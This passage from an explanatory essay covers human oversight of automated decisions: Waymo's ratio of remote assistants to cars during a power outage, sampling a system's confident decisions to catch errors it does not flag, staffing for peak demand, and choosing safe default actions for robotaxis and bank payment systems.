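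Outsiders can't easily judge how close other services are to the same point. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars ask for help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, answered a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies driverless cars, told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation.

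### Sampling, staffing and safe defaults

One reply from people who favour deferral is that staff needn't look at every doubtful case. When hundreds of cases have the same cause, a person can examine a few and give one answer for all of them. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives its cars the reason the traffic lights there are dark. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company's Chinmay Jain said that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

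Sampling the confident cases is also useful, because it is the only way to find errors that the system doesn't flag. If 2% of the program's 700 confident decisions are wrong, a clerk who checks 50 of the 700 has a 36% chance of finding no errors. If a new trick raises the error rate to 10%, that chance falls to about one in 200. A small daily sample can therefore reveal a serious change, though it is too small to measure ordinary accuracy. Sampling doesn't help the customers whose cases she didn't check, so it suits decisions that the bank can still correct.

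A company could also employ enough people for the worst day. In the made-up example, it would need three times as many staff to answer 60 requests a minute. On every other day, most of them would have nothing to do and would lose practice, as Bainbridge predicted. Trained reserves who normally do other work are cheaper, but they only help if someone calls them in time. Waymo says that a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, but at the March hearing it declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

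The most important preparation is probably choosing what the system does while it waits for a person. A bank can hold a payment for an hour, and a car can pull over to the kerb. Stopping in place is a safe default for a factory robot, but a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance. Designers also have to consider what happens if every copy of the system takes its default action at once. If a bank holds every payment in a city during a power cut, for example, people may be unable to buy food.

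A default also works only if the system recognises that it needs one. Waymo's cars recognised the dark signals, and its engineers had planned for them years before. If a car doesn't recognise a hazard, it will neither request help nor pull over, however many people are available to respond.
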